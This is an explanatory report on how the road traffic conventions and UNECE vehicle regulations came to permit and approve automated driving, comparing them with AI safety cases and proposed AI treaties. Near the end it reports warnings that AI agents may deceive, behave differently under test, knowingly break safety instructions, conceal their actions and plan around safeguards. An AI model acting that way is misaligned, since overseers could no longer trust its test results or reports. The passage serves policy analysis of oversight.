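WP.1 needed a text for governments with opposite views of the existing law. Those that thought an amendment was necessary tended to want an explicit exemption from the driver requirement. Smith explains why this alarmed the others.

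If the Vienna Convention needed an exemption for automated driving, it would be hard to argue that the nearly identical sentence in the Geneva Convention did not. But the Geneva Convention was in practice impossible to amend. A country in both treaties might have had to claim that the same car had a driver under one treaty but not the other.

The words "deemed to be satisfied" avoid this problem because governments can read them in two ways. Those that thought driverless vehicles were illegal can say that Article 34bis changed the law, since such vehicles used to fail a requirement that they are now treated as meeting, while those that thought the vehicles were already legal can say that the article only confirms how to meet that requirement. The British Department for Transport took the second view. It called the amendment "merely clarificatory" for the United Kingdom and said that no new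 domestic legislation was necessary, although it had taken a leading role in drafting the text.

Smith thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and had two benefits. It preserved WP.1's practice of deciding by consensus, and it moved the discussion from whether automated vehicles are legal to what conditions would make them reasonably safe.

WP.1 had been flexible about the convention's wording before. A 2006 amendment discouraged drivers from doing anything other than driving, and WP.1 later identified circumstances in which they may do other things. Smith points out that the official versions of the amendment also differ: drivers "shall" minimise such activities in the English version, "must avoid" them in the French and "should avoid" them in the Russian.

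The drawback of this ambiguity is that Article 34bis settles nothing for countries that belong only to the Geneva Convention, such as the United States, Japan, Spain and Ireland. They still depend on interpreting that convention as already allowing automated driving. Opponents of this interpretation can still argue that governments don't amend a treaty just to confirm what it already allows. The careful wording of Article 34bis weakens this argument but doesn't remove it.

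The method probably worked because the governments all wanted to be able to allow driverless vehicles on their own roads and disagreed only about what the treaty already meant. A similar clause could help in AI negotiations where governments agree on whether a use of AI should be lawful but disagree about whether an existing treaty already allows or prohibits it. It would be of little use where they want different outcomes. This, too, is an inference from one case.

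### What governments might have done if talks had failed

Some governments that wanted an amendment also had a commercial worry. If the technology was ready before the treaty was, countries with a more permissive reading would get ahead of them. According to Smith, some of these governments hinted that they might act by themselves if WP.1 did not decide in time. They might have:

- sent an amendment to the Secretary-General without WP.1's endorsement
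- withdrawn from the Vienna Convention
- asked for a reservation (a statement that a party does not accept a particular provision) long after ratifying, which would stand if nobody objected
- left the convention and rejoined with a reservation.

Article 49 of the Vienna Convention lets any party propose an amendment, so going around WP.1 was legally simple. However, a text from only one side would have invited objections, and about 28 objections would have stopped it. Late reservations can also succeed. United Nations records show that Honduras obtained several in February 2021, a year after it joined, because no other party objected.

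The convention was meant to make traffic rules uniform, and a reservation to the driver rule or a series of withdrawals would have made them less so. Governments that saw no need for an amendment therefore had a reason to accept one that did not contradict their position. Hints at such steps may have helped produce the compromise, but there is no direct evidence of how much. Smith observed in 2020 that the parties had so far prioritized moving forward together.

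### The proposed new instrument

Some governments wanted to go further and write a separate convention on automated driving. According to Smith, they worried that the two existing conventions would diverge. A new treaty could make the recommendations in WP.1's 2018 resolution binding and avoid the question of how to amend the old treaties.

WP.1 has a group of experts for this purpose. Members from France, Germany and Sweden drafted its work plan, which the group agreed at its second session, according to UNECE's *Programme of work of the Group of Experts* (2022). The plan had three main tasks:

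| Task | Original deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess the road safety problems that an international instrument could address | May 2022 |
| Recommend a type of instrument and its scope | December 2022 |
| Draft a first set of legal provisions for automated vehicles in international traffic | May 2023 |

The plan allowed the group to postpone all of these dates and included a reminder to the experts that the technology was at an early stage. The reference to international traffic matters because Article 34bis has effect only within each country's borders.

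The group missed the last deadline by a wide margin. UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the ninth session* (2024), for a meeting in December 2024, still lists very basic questions: what "driver" means, what roles humans have while a system does the driving, and what to do about traffic rules that the conventions address to drivers or other road users. Sweden and the United Kingdom had presented a line-by-line review of both conventions and of WP.1's 2018 and 2022 resolutions, which the group could use to help answer these questions.

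The group's mandate and working methods were also unsettled. WP.1 had been due to discuss revising its terms of reference in September 2024, following Inland Transport Committee decisions from February 2023. Sweden proposed that the group take a "serial approach instead of a parallel one", which presumably meant finishing one subject before starting the next.

United Nations timetables list further sessions of the group in September and December 2025. The United Nations' *Informal Working Group on the Safe use of Automated Vehicles in Traffic* (2025) also lists a meeting that September of an informal working group on a similar subject. The United Nations' *Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2026) lists a WP.1 session for 5 to 9 October 2026. These meetings do not appear to have produced an agreed text for a new instrument by late 2026.

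Part of the explanation is probably that Article 34bis made the matter less urgent. Parties to the Vienna Convention can now authorise driverless vehicles at home, and many countries outside it believe they always could. The experts still have to settle who or what takes the place of the driver, a question governments could postpone because the wording was ambiguous.

Smith has suggested that the companies that develop automated vehicles will in a sense drive them, because they will probably continue to supervise the vehicles, update their software and maintain their data. On this view, a new legal instrument could address those companies directly, as the existing conventions address drivers. That would be a large step, because governments have not yet agreed on what "driver" means.

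Even a finished convention would bind only the countries that joined it. It also would not fully solve the problem for governments that think the Geneva Convention prohibits driverless vehicles. Smith notes that, on that view, a new treaty can replace the old obligations only if every party to the Geneva Convention joins it. That would now mean 103 countries, 34 more than it takes to amend the Geneva Convention.

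## What do the technical regulations require of an automated vehicle?

Under Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention, a driverless vehicle counts as having a driver only if its automated driving system complies with the technical rules that apply where it is driving. When WP.1 agreed on that text in 2020, WP.29 had just written its first international rule for such a system, which covered only slow motorway traffic. In June 2026 WP.29 adopted rules for vehicles that do all the driving, on any roads the manufacturer can show they handle safely.

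The 2020 rule contains numerical requirements that can be tested, but the 2026 rules set no numerical limits on how well a vehicle must drive. Instead, the manufacturer has to use evidence to argue that its vehicle is safe, and under type approval an authority decides whether the argument is sound.

### Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping

UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the traffic ahead. The original version allowed these systems to operate only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also limited them to 60 km/h, a limit WP.29 later raised.

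The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text on Lexploria, a legal database. The Regulation defines this duty numerically for some situations, such as a slower car cutting in from the next lane.

Suppose the automated car is closing on the other car at *v* metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs *v*²/12 metres to match the other car's speed, a distance it would otherwise close in *v*/12 seconds. Regulation 157 allows another 0.35 seconds for delay. The system must therefore avoid a collision if, when the other car enters the lane, the time to impact is more than

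*v*/12 + 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, this comes to about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres. The duty applies only if the other car holds its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds.

An appendix models a competent and careful human driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Engineers can put the model driver and the system through the same simulated scenario and compare the results. If the human ignores a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping on its own, except in an emergency.

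Even Regulation 157 required more than tests. A technical service (a testing organisation that works for the approval authority) runs the tests in Annex 5. Under Annex 4, it also inspects the manufacturer's approach to safety, particularly for conditions that the tests leave out.

### Regulations 155 and 156 on cybersecurity and software

WP.29 adopted two more regulations at the same session in June 2020. Both apply to ordinary and automated cars, and both require authorities to examine the manufacturer as well as the car.

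Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must have a management system for finding and handling cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. To get a new type of vehicle approved, the manufacturer needs this certificate and must also show how it has dealt with the risks to that type, such as an attacker sending the car false messages or breaking into the company's servers.

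Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates. The manufacturer must keep track of which software its vehicles run and ensure that a failed update leaves a car in a safe state. Before releasing an update, it must check whether the change affects anything an authority has approved and, if so, return to the authority first. In September 2026 GRVA adopted further amendments to both regulations on software identification and updates, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

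### Regulation 171 on driver assistance

Regulation 171, in force since 22 September 2024, covers level 2 assistance systems. The main danger with these systems is that the driver stops paying attention, so the car must monitor the driver's engagement and warn the driver when it lapses. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) also has sections on validating the system and monitoring how it operates once customers are using it.

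As these systems improve, drivers more easily mistake them for self-driving ones. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that this confusion can lead people to trust hands-free systems too much, or to distrust them and switch them off.

### The safety standard in the 2026 rules

The two texts of June 2026, UN Regulation 185 (under the 1958 Agreement) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (under the 1998 Agreement), have largely the same content.

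Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, or at least 13 of the 62 parties counted in June. UN News had expected the new rules to be in force about a month after the vote.

NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, published a draft of the Global Technical Regulation in January 2026 in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the later changes to the parallel UN Regulation were mostly to numbering and wording, but they also affected the requirements on fallback and data recording.

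The draft's general safety standard requires the system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, as summarised in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The adopted Regulation keeps both requirements, according to the law firm Shoosmiths in *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*. The word "unreasonable" implies that some risk may remain, but the manufacturer has to justify it.

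More specifically, the system must detect and respond to whatever is relevant to its driving, follow traffic rules, and try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. It must do this in normal traffic, in critical situations and when something in the vehicle fails. The draft sets no quantitative performance limits and requires no particular technology, according to the law firm Sidley in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*.

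The draft also requires that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". Unlike Regulation 157, this clause does not mention whether a collision was foreseeable or preventable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies in the United States, called the standard unachievable because sensors can be blocked and other road users can behave unpredictably. How demanding the clause is depends largely on what counts as causing a collision, which a footnote in the draft describes as complicated.

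Some definitions also remained open, including that of a road user. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. The experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They postponed the proposal until after the vote.

### How a driverless taxi would gain approval

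A company that wants to run driverless taxis in Rotterdam could apply to the Dutch authority under Regulation 185 once the regulation is in force.

The company defines the taxi's operational design domain, the conditions in which it may drive itself. For example, the taxi might drive itself on city-centre streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, day or night, but not in snow or thick fog. It must recognise when it is about to leave these conditions and stop safely if necessary. The company has less to prove if it chooses a narrow domain, but this also limits its business.

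**Auditing the company.** The authority audits the safety management system, meaning the people and procedures the company uses to find and reduce risks, from development until the last taxi leaves service. An auditor might ask who can delay a launch, or what happens when an engineer reports a fault in a supplier's sensor. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the authority would check that the company's safety policy covers its principles, organisation and evidence of its commitment to safety. In its *Automated vehicles statement of safety principles consultation*, the British government also expects approval to cover a manufacturer's safety processes and culture.

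The company must test the taxi in simulation, on a test track and on real roads. Engineers can simulate a child stepping out from behind a parked tram thousands of times, at different speeds and in different light. On a track, they can repeat some of these runs with a real car and a dummy. Road trials expose the taxi to situations that the engineers didn't think to simulate.

The company must also show that its simulations are credible, for example by checking that they predict what happens on the track. Under a proposal for the guidance from SAE on GlobalAutoRegs, the company would have to find the root cause of any collision involving the taxi during road trials. If the system contributed, the company would have to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem.

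**Writing the safety case.** The company presents its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the taxi is acceptably safe in its domain. The argument consists of claims, reasons to believe them and evidence. For example, the company might claim that the taxi can avoid a child who steps out from behind a tram. It could argue that the taxi slows down near trams and detects people early enough to stop, and support this with simulation results, track measurements and records of road trials. If the sensors work less well in heavy rain, the company has to explain why the claim still holds or remove heavy rain from the domain.

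Someone independent then reviews the case. The January draft did not specify whether that person must come from outside the company.

**Deciding on approval.** The authority assesses the safety case and the quality of the tests behind it. It may also run its own confirmatory tests, perhaps with the child and the tram. The draft Global Technical Regulation makes such tests optional for each country. If the evidence is sufficient, the authority approves the taxi.

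Other countries that apply Regulation 185 must then accept the approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Switzerland asked in January whether the Regulation's requirements on authorities' competence also covered authorities that receive approvals, and that the United Kingdom replied that they covered only those that grant them. A Belgian authority accepting a Dutch approval would therefore be relying on the Dutch authority's competence.

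**Monitoring the fleet.** Once the taxis carry passengers, the company must keep monitoring their performance. It must notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, report on serious events soon afterwards, and describe wider trends in periodic reports. Every taxi also carries a tamper-protected recorder for safety-related data. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an electronic interface in a standard format, for example to check whether the system was driving when a crash happened.

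The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to require the distance driven as well, because five crashes in ten million kilometres are very different from five in ten thousand. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation worried about collecting too much. It argued that, under the draft's injury threshold, a trip to a pharmacy for a bandage might make a report necessary.

The company also has to keep the safety case up to date, because a new software version or an extension to the suburbs could undermine a claim that was true at approval.

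This account leaves out the people who help driverless taxis remotely. In October 2026 the United Kingdom distinguished between staff who only observe the fleet, those who give a vehicle information, those who drive it and those who disable its automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UK also suggested considering new requirements for what a vehicle must do when expected remote support does not arrive. The British paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles raises the related problem that separate approval could leave unclear who is legally responsible, and that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker. The benefit is that a supplier would not have to repeat the same assessment for every car model.

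### Why the 2026 rules rely on the manufacturer's evidence

The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March that the new rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

The best argument for this change is that no finite list of tests can cover open traffic. On a motorway, a lane-keeping system mostly deals with vehicles moving in the same direction. A taxi in Rotterdam will also meet cyclists, roadworks, police officers directing traffic and combinations of these that no regulator has written down. A manufacturer that knows the tests in advance can also tune its system to pass them without making it much safer elsewhere.

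The European Union had already issued its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that the manufacturer must supplement the tests with documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

Regulators also lacked a sound basis for numerical limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA's statement that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". A limit chosen too early might have favoured one technology or permitted something dangerous. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported the draft's focus on performance over prescriptive requirements.

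Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways of making the law on automated vehicles more concrete. Lawmakers can set metrics and checklists for manufacturers, or define "safety" and "risk" precisely. The 2026 rules depend heavily on the second, so vague definitions weaken them more than they would weaken a regulation with a formula for each manoeuvre.

### Will different authorities reach the same decision?

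A test with a numerical limit should give nearly the same result in any country, but two assessors can disagree about whether the same safety case is convincing.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the Global Technical Regulation but argued that the draft did not explain how to measure a competent and careful driver, how many test scenarios are enough or what qualifications an auditor needs. It also objected that the draft had no deadline for assessments and no procedure for appeals. In the Alliance's view, no jurisdiction yet had the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft called for, and inconsistent judgements about simulations could defeat the purpose of common rules.

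The Alliance has an interest in lighter regulation, but Consumer Reports, which wants stricter rules, also found the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria. Consumer Reports asked for independent assessment, so that a safety case would not become a "documentation exercise" in which only the manufacturer decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The Alliance instead preferred that American regulators audit companies' documents without requiring approval before vehicles go on the road.

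The British government found another problem in Regulation 185 after the vote. Some requirements have no provision on how to assess them, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Until governments fix this, one authority might examine something that another ignores.

Newer end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding how to drive, are harder to assess. Japan told the drafting group in October that such systems respond flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but that it is difficult to see why they make a decision or to find the cause of an accident. The company behind the Rotterdam taxi might be able to show that the car stops for the child in nearly every test, but not explain the exceptions. The Netherlands has proposed dealing with AI through an audited management system, like those for cybersecurity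 and software updates, so that each AI product would not need separate tests and each model update would not need a new approval. That would be quicker, but approval would depend even more on the quality of the audit.

The main effort so far to help authorities apply the requirements in the same way is a guidance and interpretation document, which sets explanations and examples beside the text of the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Some governments wanted to finish it early, while others worried that a faster timetable would disrupt their national consultations. The document went to WP.29 in November 2026, and a vote could follow in March 2027.

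The guidance will probably narrow the differences without removing them, because GlobalAutoRegs says it introduces no new obligations. For instance, the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to compare a system with a competent and careful driver, and presumes no method to be better than another. A company could use data on how a population of drivers performs, or compare particular behaviours with what a good driver would do. It has to explain its choice, but an assessor still has to judge the explanation.

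Governments are working on other answers too:

- GRVA has set up regular workshops on implementation, led by Canada, France and Japan, where authorities can compare interpretations and recommend amendments. They first met on 15 October 2026.
- The European Commission has proposed harmonising audits of safety management systems, along with recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, as GlobalAutoRegs records.
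- The Commission is also studying numerical indicators of danger. It tested several on records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832.

The indicators could make reports from different companies easier to compare, but an indicator that is reliable on average does not show that a particular taxi is safe.

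Some countries will add their own detail to the global regulation. China is preparing mandatory national standards with more specific requirements for level 3 and level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). These standards may make decisions in China more predictable, but a manufacturer that meets the global regulation could still have more work to do there. The United States is updating its voluntary guidance and plans to accept comments until July 2027.

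### Changing rules that assumed a human driver

Automated driving required changes to older regulations as well as new rules, because those on brakes, mirrors, lamps and many other parts assumed that a person was driving. For example, a rule might require a warning light that the driver can see, which makes little sense in a taxi with no driver's seat.

Expert groups under WP.29 searched the existing regulations for such assumptions. In November 2025 they feared they would miss the June 2026 deadline and suggested moving some amendments to November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025). They finished most of the work on time, submitting 92 amendment proposals across 88 regulations by June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

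The groups settled how to put an automated vehicle into a suitable mode for testing and how to monitor passengers when there is no driver. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would exempt certain types of automated vehicle from provisions on manual driving, and it also covers tasks that drivers perform besides driving.

Regulators did not let the safety case replace every older test. A draft amendment would have allowed manufacturers to use it to demonstrate a vehicle's stability, but GRVA approved removing that option in January, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This was probably sensible, because engineers can use a standard test to measure whether a heavy truck stays upright in a sharp turn, no matter who or what is steering.

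Work continues on electromagnetic compatibility, crash protection for one class of automated vehicle, and lamps that would show other road users when a vehicle is driving itself. Japan has proposed lamps at the front and rear, citing surveys in four countries in which about 70 per cent of respondents wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a vehicle was driving itself.

### Comparison with AI developers' safety cases

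AI developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. These typically identify dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the tests and safeguards the company will use before releasing a model that might have them. A safety case for a model, like one for an automated taxi, uses claims, arguments and evidence to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

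Researchers have begun to connect vehicle safety with the safety of AI agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security in AI agents, discusses the standards that encourage carmakers to write explicit safety cases and link each requirement to a test. It also describes the EU's requirements for risk management, logging and monitoring as consistent with its own principles for agents, which call for developers to control releases and keep evidence of what a system did.

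The frameworks differ from vehicle approval in who decides. An AI company generally writes its own framework, judges whether its model meets it, and can later revise the framework. Consumer Reports' concern about safety cases that nobody outside the company has reviewed would also apply to these frameworks.

To judge either kind of safety case, a regulator would need a claim specific enough to test, access to the evidence (including failed tests), and staff able to find weaknesses in the argument. It would also need to be able to run its own tests and refuse approval. These conditions are inferred from the vehicle rules and criticism of them.

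The first condition is harder to meet for general-purpose AI. The Rotterdam taxi has a defined area and one main task, and its regulator can compare it with a human driver. People use a general-purpose model for thousands of tasks, many of which its developer did not anticipate, and some have no obvious human standard for comparison. Experience after release may also help less. Regulators can learn from minor crashes before many people die, but a single successful misuse of a model to make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so the decision would have to rest much more on evidence gathered before release.

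## How closely do agreements on advanced AI resemble rules for vehicles?

As of late 2026, no treaty in force limits how capable an AI model may become or requires a licence to build one. Governments have signed a human rights convention on AI that has not yet taken effect, set up a scientific panel and started several sets of talks. Proposals for stricter treaties come mostly from researchers and campaigners.

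Proposed treaties to limit advanced AI differ from the road amendments in a basic way, because they would stop companies and governments from building something they want. The amendments removed a legal obstacle to driverless vehicles, which governments and carmakers wanted.

### Agreements and talks in late 2026

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention needs five ratifications to take effect,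 including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more signatories must ratify, including three members.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) criticised the rule for other companies as unclear, because private companies do so much of the development.

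The convention also leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI. Parties need not apply it to national security, and it does not cover defence. The European Commission (2025) attributes the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's statute. The convention also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Parties must manage risks, consider for themselves whether they need to ban certain uses, and, within two years of joining, report on what they have done.

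The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence but cannot make rules. In their preliminary report of July 2026, they warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that the panel will be useful only if it balances scientific independence with political legitimacy.

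The first dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs reported that views still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The second dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also seek agreement on which areas of AI governance to prioritise, in time for a wider UN review of digital policy that September.

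The United States and China have begun separate talks. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which name the dialogue differently because the White House calls AI "super intelligence". In November the governments were still developing the channel and planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

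The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a national arrangement between the US government and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It calls for safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

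The internal controls and audits in the voluntary superintelligence accord resemble the safety management systems that the 2026 vehicle rules require. But an authority applying UN Regulation 185 can refuse to approve a vehicle, while the accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

Many more countries have endorsed general principles. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics has the support of 193 countries, and the OECD and the G20 have issued recommendations of their own. None of these is legally binding, according to Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*

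### Proposals to limit or license advanced AI

Researchers have proposed much stricter agreements. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes two common types. Under one, countries would develop certain kinds of advanced AI in a joint project focused on safety. Under the other, an international institution would set standards, monitor compliance, look for unauthorised development or certify national regulators.

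*Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium of states that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban all other development of advanced AI, but still allow companies to build narrower systems. The proposal does not address whether such a ban is politically feasible.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed a certification system for countries. An international AI organisation would certify each country that regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard, and the country would license or otherwise supervise its companies. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal covers only civilian AI.

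The most restrictive of the three is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Under this agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, track AI chips and prohibit some kinds of research. People could keep using existing AI systems. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

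There is some public pressure for an international agreement on advanced AI. In October 2026, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an agreement to slow AI down. The danger of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The announcements that followed included no limit on AI development.

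### Incentives to permit and incentives to restrain

The following comparison is an inference from how the agreements work.

If a car-exporting country joins the 1958 Agreement, mutual recognition opens foreign markets to its carmakers and exposes them to more competition at home, but only under the Regulations it chooses to apply. The country loses little if a neighbour stays out, and every new member makes membership more valuable to the others.

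A country with a leading AI company faces a different choice when it considers a treaty that would halt the development of more capable models. If it joined, it would lose income immediately, and perhaps a military advantage. The risk of disaster would fall, but its rivals would share that benefit even if they didn't join. The worst outcome for the country is to stop while a rival continues.

Suppose there are two such countries. Each country that stops loses 3 units and makes both countries safer by 2 units. The table shows the result for the first country.

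| | Second country stops | Second country continues |
|---|---|---|
| First country stops | +1 | −1 |
| First country continues | +2 | 0 |

The first country is one unit better off if it continues, whatever the second does. The second can reason in the same way, so both continue and get 0, although each would get 1 if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty can solve it by making continuing less attractive, for example with trade penalties, but other countries must be able to detect violations.

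The calculation changes if a single developer anywhere could cause the disaster, because stopping then brings no safety unless both countries stop. Let *V* be the value to a country of a joint stop, *c* the cost of stopping, and *p* the probability that the other country will stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

*p* > *c*/*V*.

If a country loses 3 by stopping and values a joint stop (*V*) at 4, stopping is worthwhile only if it thinks the probability that its rival will also stop (*p*) is above 75 per cent. If it values a joint stop at 30, the threshold falls to 10 per cent. Governments that take the danger more seriously therefore need less trust in each other. Scientific assessments can change their estimate of *V*, and inspections their estimate of *p*.

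The road amendments did not depend on that kind of trust. A country that allowed driverless taxis lost nothing if its neighbour banned them, and the neighbour did not have to change anything under Article 34bis.

Smith reports that some governments feared falling behind more permissive countries, which gave them a reason to agree on amending the Vienna Convention. In AI, the same fear is a reason to avoid limits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the White House accord as a call for companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

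Vehicle rules also restrain companies, so the contrast between permitting and restraining is not absolute. A manufacturer that wants approval under Regulation 185 must accept audits, produce a safety case and report serious events. Manufacturers comply because approval lets them sell their vehicles. The certification proposal by Trager and colleagues would use the same incentive, since a country that regulated its AI developers properly would keep its access to foreign markets and chips.

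That incentive would probably work best on countries that depend on foreign buyers or suppliers. It would have less effect on the United States and China, which have large domestic markets, and the least effect on governments that want a model mainly for their own armed forces or intelligence agencies.

### Other similarities and differences

Armies can use driverless trucks, but the rules for robotaxis have little effect on which army has the better ones. Limits on AI are harder to confine to civilian use. A general-purpose model that finds faults in a company's software can also find them in an enemy's, so limiting the civilian product would also limit a military one. The Council of Europe's negotiators avoided this problem by leaving defence out of their AI treaty. A treaty meant to limit the most capable models would have a very large gap if it did the same.

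Far fewer companies build the most advanced AI models than build cars. Most of these AI developers are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two governments could cover most of the field. That makes bargaining simpler, but either country could defeat the agreement by refusing to join. No single country had that much influence over the vehicle rules. The 1958 Agreement grew even though the United States never joined it.

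A badly designed driverless taxi endangers people on the streets where it runs, so a government can protect its residents by keeping the taxi out. But a company with servers in one country can offer an AI model to users around the world. Even if a government bans the model, its residents can still suffer from fraud or cyberattacks that people abroad carry out with it. This weakens the case for copying Article 34bis, under which each government decides only for its own territory.

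When a car is recalled for a mechanical fault, its owner has to bring it in, and some owners never do. An AI model is easier to recall if the developer runs it on its own servers, because the developer can withdraw it from all users within hours. A model is harder to recall than a car once the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone may have copied them, and neither the developer nor a regulator can get the copies back. An AI agreement could therefore reasonably require more evidence before the release of weights than before the launch of an online service.

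Vehicle and AI regulators both have to judge from limited tests how a product will behave in use, and products can behave differently when tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's engineers had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. An AI model could behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to.

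AI agents may learn to deceive without anyone intending it. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) calls it an open question whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence that such an agent is safe than that a taxi's brakes are.

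Governments had been writing vehicle rules together under the 1958 Agreement for six decades before they formed GRVA. They already had voting procedures, technical staff and test laboratories, and many of the delegates knew each other, so they could add automated driving to a system that worked. By contrast, the UN panel on AI first met in March 2026, and the conference of the parties to the Council of Europe's convention cannot meet until the convention takes effect. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to build most of these working relationships while they wrote the rules.

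### Lessons from nuclear, chemical, aviation and shipping agreements

Most published comparisons start from arms control. Wasil and colleagues studied five arrangements, chosen because they cover technologies with both civilian and military uses: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the START treaties on nuclear arsenals, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and related technology.

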